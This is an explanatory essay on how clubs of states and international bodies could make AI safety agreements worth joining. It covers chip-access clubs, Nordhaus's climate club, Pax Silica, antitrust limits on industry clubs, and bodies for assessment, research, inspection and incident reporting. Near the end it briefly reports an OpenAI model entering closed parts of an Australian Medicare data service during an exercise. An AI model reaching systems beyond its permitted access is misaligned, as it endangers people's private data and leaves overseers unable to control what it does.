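A government can force companies in its territory to pay a levy, but other states will collect one only if they choose to. An international agreement on AI safety therefore has to make joining worthwhile. One way is to form a club whose members share something valuable and withhold it from non-members.

Outsiders benefit from greater safety whether or not they contribute, so club members reward cooperation with a benefit they can withhold, such as advanced chips, access to AI models, technical help or entry to their markets.

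### When joining pays

A state that considers only its own interest joins if:

value of the attached benefit + penalty avoided > net cost of complying

The net cost is what the club's rules cost the state, minus what the state gains from the extra safety its own compliance brings.

Suppose a club requires strict testing of frontier models. Members may buy one another's advanced chips, and outsiders pay a tariff on what they sell to members. The table gives invented figures for three states, in billions of dollars a year.

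| State | Net cost of complying | Value of chip access | Tariff avoided | Gain from joining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Small AI industry** | 2 | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| **Medium AI industry** | 6 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| **Large AI industry and some chips of its own** | 15 | 3 | 6 | −6 |

The small state would join for the chips alone, but the medium state joins only because of the tariff. The large state stays out. To bring it in, members would have to more than double the tariff or relax the rules until complying cost the large state less than 9. Relaxing the rules would also weaken them for the other two states.

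Only members charge the tariff, so its effect also depends on who has already joined. A club that would hold together with many members may therefore never get started.

### Why agreements without a reward stay small

The economist James Buchanan set out the theory of clubs in 1965, using a shared swimming pool as an example. Each new member lowers the others' share of the cost but makes the pool more crowded, so the club should grow until these two effects balance. New members don't reduce the benefit others get from a safer world, so a safety club gains from every state that joins. But chips are scarce, so existing members may want to keep them for themselves.

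In *Climate Clubs*, the economist William Nordhaus (2015) lists four conditions for a successful club: members can share the good, each gains more than it contributes, they can exclude or penalise outsiders with little loss to themselves, and none wants to leave. An ordinary treaty on a global public good fails the third condition, and so it usually fails the fourth.

In 1994 Scott Barrett studied which environmental treaties could survive without outside enforcement. He looked for stable coalitions, groups of cooperating states that no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining. He found that these coalitions tend to be small, and that large ones tend to form only when there is little to gain from cooperating.

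Suppose each unit of safety effort is worth 1 to each of ten identical states. Making q units costs a state q²/2, so each further unit costs more than the last. If each state considers only itself, it stops at one unit, and the total is 10. If the states maximised their joint net benefit, each would make 10 units, for a total of 100.

Each member of a coalition of k states makes k units, because each unit is worth k to the group. If one member leaves, the others cut back to k − 1 units each, and the one that left makes one. The table compares what a member gets by staying and by leaving. It omits the effort of states already outside the coalition, which is the same in both cases.

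| Members (k) | Staying: k²/2 | Leaving: (k − 1)² + ½ |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 4 | 8 | 9.5 |
| 10 | 50 | 81.5 |

A stable coalition has at most three members, and a coalition of three raises the total only from 10 to 16. Nordhaus finds the same limit for identical countries that cut carbon emissions. The limit doesn't depend on the number of countries or the damage from emissions, so greater danger alone would not produce a larger coalition.

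A benefit reserved for members can hold a larger group together, especially if the rules are modest. Suppose all ten states agree to make q units each, and the others would keep to the agreement if one left. A state that left would then gain (q − 1)²/2. At the ideal level of 10 units, the benefit would have to be worth more than 40.5 to each state. At 3 units, anything above 2 would be enough, and the agreement would still secure about 40 per cent of the possible gain. A safety club should therefore probably start with modest rules and tighten them as its benefits become more valuable.

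### Nordhaus's climate club

In the club Nordhaus proposes, every member prices carbon emissions at or above an agreed minimum. Members also charge a small, uniform tariff on all imports from non-members. The tariff's purpose is to make countries join, so he deliberately does not base it on the carbon in each product.

He tested the idea in a model of 15 regions, with four target carbon prices and tariffs from 0 to 10 per cent. No region joined without a tariff. At prices of $12.50 and $25 a ton, most or all joined even with very low tariffs. At $50, a 5 per cent tariff came close to achieving the target. At $100, even a 10 per cent tariff left some regions outside, and with medium tariffs so many stayed out that the world's average carbon price was lower than under the $50 target.

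One of his examples shows how the tariff changes a country's choice. Suppose all other rich countries have joined at a price of $25. Without a tariff, joining would leave the United States $8.2 billion a year worse off. A 4 per cent tariff turns this into a gain of $44.1 billion. The difference comes from avoiding a $15.6 billion loss on its exports and gaining $36.7 billion by taxing imports from the remaining outsiders.

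The second amount is more doubtful, because Nordhaus assumes that outsiders do not retaliate and proposes changing trade law to forbid retaliation. If the United States gained nothing from its own tariffs, its advantage from joining would shrink to $7.4 billion, and a fairly mild trade war could eliminate that advantage.

The Montreal Protocol is good evidence that trade penalties can work. It restricted trade in ozone-damaging chemicals with countries outside the treaty, and in 1990 its members set up a fund to cover developing countries' costs. Every member of the United Nations has since joined. But substitutes for the chemicals turned out to be fairly cheap, so the net cost of complying was low.

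### A club in the laboratory

Casari and Tavoni (2024), in *Climate clubs in the laboratory*, tested a club in which sanctions hurt both the players who imposed them and their targets, who could retaliate. They put 315 students into groups of three, each with a small, a medium and a large player, for 30 rounds. In every round, players either kept 12 points or contributed them to a common project. Contributing helped the group, but contributors got back less than they put in.

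In the club version, players could also choose a treaty. Those who chose it contributed only if at least one other player chose it too, and they had to punish anyone who refused to contribute. Each sanction took 1 point from the punisher and 2 points from a large target, 5 from a medium one or 8 from a small one, much as a trade sanction hurts a small economy more.

Players contributed 56 per cent of the time with the club and 44 per cent without it, a difference that was only marginally significant. They earned 7 per cent less with the club, because the extra contributions added about 0.6 points per round to average earnings while sanctions and retaliation took away 1.6. Small players' earnings fell most, from 15.3 points to 12.8, while large players' earnings rose from 14.3 to 14.7.

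Casari and Tavoni describe the experiment as a stress test. The overall loss depends on what the extra cooperation is worth, and preventing an AI catastrophe could be worth far more than a few points. The harm to small players is more worrying, because it comes from their greater vulnerability to sanctions, and small countries are more vulnerable in the same way.

### Designs for AI

Three papers apply this reasoning to AI. In *International Governance of Civilian AI*, Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023) propose that an international organisation certify states whose regulation meets minimum standards. In *Chips for Peace*, O'Keefe (2024) proposes that the United States and its allies share AI's benefits with states that regulate it safely. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) describes a Secure Chips Agreement modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation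 Treaty, and a partnership in which allied governments and companies would train frontier models together.

| Design | What outsiders would lose | Who would enforce it | Nearest equivalent in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Certified jurisdictions** | The right to sell AI products to members, and members' chips | Members, through their own trade laws | Similar systems for aviation and finance, but apparently none for AI |
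| **Chips for Peace** | Chips, cloud computing and frontier models | Members, with international inspections and peer reviews | Export controls, which have no general safety condition |
| **Secure Chips Agreement** | Advanced chips | Exporting states, relying on an international agency's certificates | The same export controls |
| **Allied partnership** | A place in the joint project and the chips it uses | The United States and its partners | Pax Silica, a looser partnership on supply chains |

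Certification already works in aviation. The US regulator checks whether other countries supervise their airlines to international standards, and airlines from countries that fail cannot start new routes to the United States. Certifying states rather than companies would keep foreign inspectors out of AI laboratories, which should ease fears about stolen secrets. States without enough experts could ask the international body to monitor their companies for them. The scheme does not cover military AI.

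The import ban would be much harder to apply to AI than to aircraft. An official can turn away an airline but cannot tell by looking at a car whether an uncertified model helped design it. A ban on exporting chips is more practical because so few companies make them. Belfield notes that many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three suppliers, whereas each item covered by the main nuclear export controls has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. He suggests giving every advanced chip a unique identity, recording each sale and checking at random that the chips are where their owners say they are. These chip controls depend on frontier AI continuing to need enormous numbers of advanced chips.

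### Sharing benefits that members can take back

Chips for Peace also offers rewards to states that have no frontier AI industry. O'Keefe suggests cheaper access to advanced models, help in adapting them to local needs, computing capacity, training and cash. States that expect to gain most from AI would pay for this. Poorer states would help design the scheme from the beginning, because many of them think similar promises about nuclear technology fell short.

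He warns that a state could take the benefits and then leave. This has happened with nuclear technology. India's first nuclear explosive, tested in 1974, used plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. A club could cut off access within minutes to a model running on its members' servers, but it couldn't recall a copy it had already handed over. Benefits that are easy to withdraw hold a club together better, but they are less attractive because they leave the recipient dependent on its benefactors.

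Disputes over how to divide the benefits can also break up a club. Suppose three states share a gain of 300 equally and can change the division by majority vote. Two of them could agree to take 110 each and leave 80 for the third. The third could then offer one of them more than 110 to switch sides. Nordhaus leaves payments between members out of his model for this reason, though he would exempt the poorest countries from the carbon price. If members fixed a formula in advance, such as one based on income per person, they would have less to bargain over.

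### Clubs that already control access to AI

In early 2025 the US government issued a rule to control access to advanced chips worldwide. According to the Carnegie Endowment, the rule divided countries into close allies with almost no restrictions, countries under arms embargoes that could buy no advanced chips, and a large group in between. The Trump administration announced that it would drop the rule just before most of it took effect that May. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, recommended working with the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia on data centres, with safeguards to stop them from overtaking the United States in computing power. Both schemes mainly protect security and America's advantage rather than reward countries for regulating AI well.

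Pax Silica, an American-led partnership, has come closer to forming a club. Seven countries founded it in December 2025, and it had 25 signatories by August 2026, according to ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026). In the *Pax Silica Declaration*, members say they will try to give trusted partners access to every layer of AI technology, from minerals to frontier models. The declaration sets no safety standard and no penalties.

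In a separate *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*, 35 countries call for a "pro-growth regulatory environment". Jacob Helberg, the US official who promotes the partnership, said that the United States would resist "burdensome regulations" from abroad, according to New India Abroad's *US pushes Pax Silica in AI era pivot*. Members of a club can reward any behaviour they like, including light regulation. A government that valued its access to American chips might hesitate to pass a safety law that Washington disliked.

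So far, Pax Silica probably offers too little to exert much pressure. Bean, in *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, supports the initiative but found few tangible results by mid-2026. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) reports that the United States and nine partners had signed a further declaration by early December, but that it was unclear how they would pay for a proposed $250 million fund. If the partnership comes to control access to chips, a later American government could add a safety condition without building a new club.

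### Industry clubs and competition law

Companies can form clubs too. The main one for frontier developers is the Frontier Model Forum, whose members agreed in 2025 to share information about weaknesses in their models, threats and worrying capabilities. The information is useful, but a developer could lose access to it and still sell its products, so the Forum has little power over a careless member and even less over a company that never joined.

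A stronger industry club would soon run into competition law. In the 1930s a guild of American dress designers refused to supply shops that also sold copies of their designs. The Supreme Court ruled in 1941 that the boycott was illegal, even if the copying was wrong. Developers that jointly refused to work with a reckless rival, or pressed a chipmaker to stop supplying it, could face the same objection.

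Developers that coordinate may violate antitrust law even if their intentions are good. The National Society of Professional Engineers forbade its members to compete on price, arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. In 1978 the Supreme Court refused to accept that competition itself was a threat to safety, and said that such arguments should be made to Congress. An agreement among AI developers to slow down would rest on a very similar claim.

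Competition authorities have good reason to be suspicious of agreements between competitors. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million because they had agreed with Daimler not to clean diesel exhaust better than the rules required. Members of an AI club could likewise agree on the lowest level of safety that suited them all.

Companies can still cooperate in many ways. Askell and colleagues recommend joint research on shared problems and more outside oversight, neither of which requires companies to limit what they sell. A 1984 American law reduces the potential damages for registered joint research projects, and companies can ask the Justice Department in advance whether it would challenge a plan. Stricter arrangements would be safer if a government offered the reward itself, for instance by buying AI only from developers that meet a standard.

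### Where a club can fail

The most dangerous developer may be in a state that stays outside the club. This matters because preventing a catastrophe can depend on the weakest link. In the example of three states, the one with the largest AI industry had the most to lose by complying. O'Keefe accepts that Chips for Peace would be much weaker without China if China succeeded in making its own advanced chips. Excluding a country gives it a stronger reason to develop its own chips, and once it has succeeded, the threat of exclusion has little effect. Members may therefore get better terms if they negotiate with China while it still wants their chips.

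Sanctions also cost the members that impose them. A small tariff can enrich the countries that charge it, as in Nordhaus's model, but a country that refuses to sell chips loses the profit. Each exporter would therefore rather leave enforcement to the others, as the five developers did with inspections. Trager and colleagues propose making enforcement a condition of certification, so a state that kept selling to outsiders would lose its certification and be treated as an outsider too. They concede that if a major market left, others might follow.

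A rival power might offer similar benefits on easier terms. In the example, the state with a medium AI industry gains only 1 by joining. If another country offered it chips worth 2 for staying out, with no safety conditions, the state would do better outside the club. O'Keefe expects this kind of competition from China, whose technological aid comes with fewer conditions. Two clubs competing for members could each weaken their rules, much as states might when competing for companies.

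Poorer states may see such a club as a cartel in which rich countries keep the best technology and decide who deserves it. Small players lost out in laboratory experiments, which suggests that the fear is reasonable. Trager and colleagues would give countries without frontier developers seats on the certifying body's board, but powerful states may refuse to join unless they have more influence than the rest. Rich countries have most of the bargaining power at first because they have the chips. Poorer countries have more bargaining power if a rival club also wants them, or if the rules need nearly every country's cooperation to work.

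## International bodies that supply the good directly

A club can reward states for cooperating, but its members still have to do the safety work themselves. An international body can do part of it for them by pooling their money, producing findings they all accept, checking whether they keep their promises, and making each state's promise conditional on the others'.

Suppose a shared safety laboratory would cost $900 million a year and be worth $150 million a year to each of ten states. No state would build it alone. If a body collects pledges that take effect only when all ten have signed, each state can safely promise $90 million and will gain $60 million. But this works only if the others would abandon the laboratory when one state refused. Nine states could pay $100 million each and still gain $50 million, so the tenth might hold out and get the research for nothing. Even seven states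 splitting the cost would gain about $21 million each, so as many as three could hope to free ride.

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) describes four possible institutions: a commission to assess the science, an organisation to set standards and perhaps inspect, a project for safety research, and a partnership to give more countries access to advanced AI. It proposes no separate body for emergencies, the area in which the United States and China have since agreed to build something together.

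By late 2026, several bodies were doing parts of this work.

| Body | Task | Members | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| **International AI Safety Report** | Assess the evidence on general-purpose AI | More than 100 experts, with advisers from over 30 countries and organisations | The UK government hosts the secretariat |
| **UN scientific panel** | Assess AI's opportunities, risks and effects | 40 experts | Mainly existing UN resources |
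| **Alignment Project** | Fund research on alignment | Governments, companies and charities, led by the UK | About £27 million |
| **Network of national AI institutes** | Compare ways of testing models | Founded by nine countries and the EU | Each member pays for its own institute |
| **US–China incident channel** | Warn of serious incidents | Two governments | No public budget |

### Scientific assessment

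Governments that disagree about a danger are unlikely to share the cost of preventing it. Scientists can't give them a known threshold, which helped groups cooperate in Barrett and Dannenberg's experiments, but they can give rival governments a shared assessment of the danger to start from.

Governments commissioned the International AI Safety Report, which Yoshua Bengio chairs, at a summit in Britain in 2023. The United States backed the first edition, published in January 2025, but not the second, which came out a year later.

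The UN General Assembly set up its own panel in August 2025. When it appointed the 40 members in February 2026, 117 states voted in favour and only the United States and Paraguay voted against. The members serve for three years in a personal capacity and do not cover military AI. They published a preliminary report on 1 July. According to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), the report covers seven areas, from the science of AI to human rights, and warns that it may be too late to act by the time the evidence is clear. Bengio co-chairs this panel too, with the journalist Maria Ressa. Having a chair in common should make the two assessments easier to reconcile, but it also makes any agreement between them weaker evidence that they are right.

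Ho and colleagues' main worry about such a commission was political interference. Their model is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). For one of its recent assessments, 234 scientists drew on 14,000 papers. Research on the risks of advanced AI is much thinner, which leaves more room for governments to push their own views. Tony Oweke, who negotiated on AI at the UN for 134 developing countries, argues in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that governments need assessments that take account of political realities, while scientists need freedom from political influence to be credible.

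Companies and donors can also influence a panel. Ahmed (2026), in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties*, reports that the UN panel has close ties to donors who financed the AI companies it assesses, though this is one outlet's investigation. Excluding everyone with such ties might deprive the panel of much of its expertise, so disclosure is probably a better remedy.

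Free riding does little harm to scientific assessment because assessments cost so little. IPCC authors work without pay, and the panel's budget is usually below 10 million Swiss francs a year. A single willing government can cover most of the cost of an assessment, as Britain has done for the International AI Safety Report.

### A shared safety laboratory

Joint research costs far more. Ho and colleagues propose an AI Safety Project to which many states would contribute. It would have its own computing power and engineers, and would get access to leading developers' models through agreements with them.

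Two examples are CERN, the European physics laboratory, and ITER, an experimental fusion reactor in France. CERN's 25 member states together pay more than a billion Swiss francs a year, roughly in proportion to national income. ITER's members include the United States, China and Russia, which shows that rivals can build something expensive together. But the project is many years late, and the United States left for several years before rejoining in 2003.

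AI safety has no international effort on this scale. The closest is the Alignment Project, which had raised about £27 million by February 2026, roughly an eighth of what Anthropic may have spent on computing power for safety research in a single quarter. The European Commission has started a scheme that officials compare to CERN, but it mainly helps scientists use AI in their own fields.

Developers may not want to give a shared laboratory access to their models, because a visiting researcher could copy a model or learn how to build one. Ho and colleagues reply that the access researchers need depends on their work. Outsiders can develop tests for dangerous capabilities with the same access as a paying customer. Interpretability researchers need the model itself, but they can often work on an older, less sensitive one.

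The laboratory might also draw safety researchers away from the companies building the systems, where they may be most useful. Ho and colleagues suggest letting researchers work at both. That would help, although a researcher with two employers might hesitate to publish something embarrassing to one of them.

Proponents expect the countries and companies most worried about AI to start the project, and want membership to widen later so that developers everywhere trust and use its findings.

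Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a more radical version in 2023, in which a single multinational laboratory would be the only place allowed to develop the most advanced AI. This would end the race by leaving only one developer. It would also concentrate enormous power in one institution, and somebody would have to check that no country was secretly running a rival laboratory.

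### Standards and inspection

An international body can inspect governments or the dangerous activity itself. The International Civil Aviation Organization inspects governments. It sets safety standards and audits how well each of its 193 member states supervises its own airlines, on a budget of around 120 million Canadian dollars a year.

The Financial Action Task Force does something similar against money laundering without a treaty. It has about 40 members, but more than 200 jurisdictions have committed to its standards. Ho and colleagues say that many states adopt them out of self-interest. These states are partly motivated by fear of being put on its public list of countries with weak controls. In a 2021 working paper for the International Monetary Fund, Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold estimated that being listed reduces a country's capital inflows by an average of 7.6 per cent of GDP.

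An AI body of this kind would need agreed tests, which the network of national AI institutes could help develop. Nine countries, including the United States, Britain, Japan and Kenya, founded the network with the EU in 2024. Its members have run joint tests of AI models to find out why their results differ. The network cannot impose rules, and China is not a member. In December 2025 the members dropped the word "safety" from its name, which is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

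The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear material directly. It has about 180 members and a regular budget of more than €400 million a year. For AI, the closest equivalent to uranium is advanced chips, because frontier models need so many. Suppose a state declared a million chips but secretly moved 5 per cent of them elsewhere. Inspectors who looked for 60 of the declared chips, chosen at random, would have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one missing (1 − 0.95⁶⁰). This method would not require access to any model, but it could not detect chips that the state never declared.

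Inspectors have missed undeclared activity before. Until 1991, Iraq ran a secret nuclear weapons programme, partly at a complex that the IAEA regularly visited. The agency gained wider powers afterwards. The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors, and negotiations to add them collapsed in 2001.

Ho and colleagues cite estimates that the computing cost of reaching a given level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. At that rate, a model that costs $100 million to train today would cost $1 million in four years, and a much smaller data centre could train it. Inspecting large data centres would therefore delay access to frontier capabilities, but could not prevent it indefinitely.

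The nuclear comparison also fails because the IAEA's compulsory inspections mainly apply to states without nuclear weapons. The five recognised nuclear powers decide for themselves which facilities to open to inspectors, whereas an AI agency would have to inspect the two leading AI powers first. A better precedent is the 1987 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union banned a class of missiles. Under it, each country kept inspectors continuously at the gates of one of the other's missile factories for 13 years.

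### Incident response

After the explosion at Chernobyl in April 1986, the Soviet Union said nothing publicly until workers at a Swedish nuclear plant detected the radiation. Five months later, states adopted a convention that obliges them to notify the IAEA and affected countries of any nuclear accident whose radiation could spread across borders.

No similar duty exists for AI. The closest proposal to a response body is Ho and colleagues' partnership for access to advanced AI. Its members could use the technology to repair weaknesses in critical infrastructure and to study new threats before others could exploit them. However, any system good enough for this work might also be good at attacking the same infrastructure, so members would need to strictly control who could use it.

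The most promising step so far is a dialogue between the United States and China, the two countries that lead in AI. In Beijing in May 2026, Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to new talks on AI safety (Chow, 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). Officials held the first session in September as part of trade negotiations (Global Times, 2026, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*). The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security (Sedensky, 2026, *Bessent*).

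At the end of Xi's visit to Washington that month, the governments announced a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two official texts, which are almost identical, except that the American one refers to "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, and the Chinese one to AI. The difference could matter if the governments disagreed about which systems the channel covered.

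Neither the United States nor China has explained what counts as an incident. By mid-November they had not said publicly who would staff the channel or what should happen after a warning, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). It cites Christopher LaRoche, who warned in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that, without shared criteria, one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack. A channel also fails if one side does not answer, as happened in February 2023, when China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon.

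Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent describes an agreement that AI should not act autonomously in major military operations. This extends a 2024 understanding between Xi and President Joe Biden that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. But *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) points out that neither side has explained how the new agreement will work. In the same week, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, and Bessent said that American laboratories needed to keep their lead.

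The two governments have therefore made most progress where cooperation requires them to give up the least. If an AI system runs out of control, each would rather hear about it from the other than have to guess whether it is under attack, and sharing such warnings doesn't require either to slow its AI development. They have much less reason to report an incident that would embarrass them or reveal a secret capability. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) argues that the governments need a habit of talking before an emergency. Trump and Xi have another opportunity to talk in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

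Even a well-run channel between Washington and Beijing would leave out other countries. During an exercise in June 2026, an OpenAI model entered parts of an Australian Medicare data service that were closed to the public. Australia's government learned of this only in September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). A duty to notify other countries, like the one adopted after Chernobyl, would have entitled Australia to a warning.

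### Who pays the bill

An international body can ask its members for voluntary contributions or calculate what each must pay (assessed contributions). Voluntary funding is quick to arrange and lets willing members start without waiting for the rest. But it invites free riding, and donors can influence the body's work by threatening to stop paying or by funding only projects they like.

The UN sets its members' contributions mainly by national income. For 2025 to 2027, the United States pays the maximum share of the regular budget, 22 per cent, China pays 20 per cent, and the poorest countries pay as little as 0.001 per cent. If the $900 million laboratory used this formula, the United States would pay $198 million and the smallest contribution would be $9,000.

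States can fail to pay the contributions they are assessed. At the end of 2025, members owed the UN's regular budget a record $1.57 billion. UN officials said early in 2026 that the United States accounted for more than 95 per cent of this debt, and Secretary-General António Guterres warned of "imminent financial collapse". Under the UN Charter, a state loses its vote in the General Assembly only when its arrears equal or exceed its dues for the previous two years, so a government can stay far behind without penalty. If the United States withheld its whole share, the other members would have to pay 28 per cent more to keep the budget intact.

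A state can lower its dues by refusing to pay them. In the 1990s the US Congress withheld money from the United Nations and demanded reforms, and in 2000 the other members cut the maximum share of the budget that one state pays from 25 to 22 per cent. A state can also leave, as the United States did when it withdrew from the World Health Organization in January 2026 with about $260 million in dues unpaid.

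Some of this nonpayment reflects disagreement rather than free riding, since many American politicians think these bodies do poor work, but the effect on the budget is the same. Assessed contributions still work better than voluntary ones, because most states pay and everyone can see which have not.

A third way to fund an international body is to charge fees. The World Intellectual Property Organization gets more than 90% of its income from companies that use its patent and trademark services, so it depends little on government dues. An AI body could likewise charge developers to certify their models, if certification opened enough markets to justify the fee. It would find it harder to fund basic research this way, because nobody has to pay for research that everyone can read.

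### Speed, sovereignty and control by rich states

Treaties are often slow to take effect. States signed a treaty banning all nuclear tests in 1996, but it can take effect only after 44 named countries have ratified it, and the United States and China are among those that have not. Encouragingly, the treaty's monitoring stations have operated for years anyway, and they detected all six of North Korea's tests. The convention after Chernobyl took only five months, but governments had just seen the disaster it was meant to address. Ho and colleagues think AI is moving too fast for the usual methods of setting standards. They suggest working with faster expert groups and letting small groups of states deal with urgent risks first.

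Governments also resist outside control. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States would "totally reject" attempts by international bodies to assert central control over AI. This resistance is a serious obstacle to inspections, but less so to a scientific panel or a shared laboratory, which can't order a government to do anything. But states accept limits on their sovereignty when they get something in return. The Soviet Union let American inspectors watch one of its missile factories in exchange for letting Soviet inspectors watch one in Utah.

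Poorer countries, by contrast, fear that a few rich states will write the rules for everyone. In *Governing AI for Humanity*, the UN's High-level Advisory Body on AI (2024) found that 118 countries, mostly in the global South, belonged to none of seven prominent international AI governance initiatives. China has appealed to such countries by proposing a World AI Cooperation Organization with headquarters in Shanghai. But if every state had equal control, states with frontier developers might stay out. The IAEA has a workable compromise, in which technically advanced states hold 13 of the 35 seats on its board and the full membership elects the rest by region.

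### What other countries can do without Washington and Beijing

Scientific assessment is the easiest function to carry out if one or both leading powers refuse to take part. The UN panel has published findings even though the United States voted against commissioning them. Without both governments' support, however, those findings are less likely to change what American and Chinese developers do.

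Other countries could also pay for a shared laboratory, though they would have to rely on models that developers publish or choose to share. They could warn one another about incidents in their own networks, but many warnings would come too late if the company or government responsible for a system kept quiet.

Inspection of frontier AI development needs both the United States and China to take part. Neither is likely to open its data centres to inspectors unless the other does, and a body that inspected only Britain, France and Japan would miss most of the danger. Those three countries could still develop inspection methods by counting chips and testing secure monitoring equipment in their own data centres. The United States and China would then not have to spend the first years of any future agreement inventing a way to verify it.
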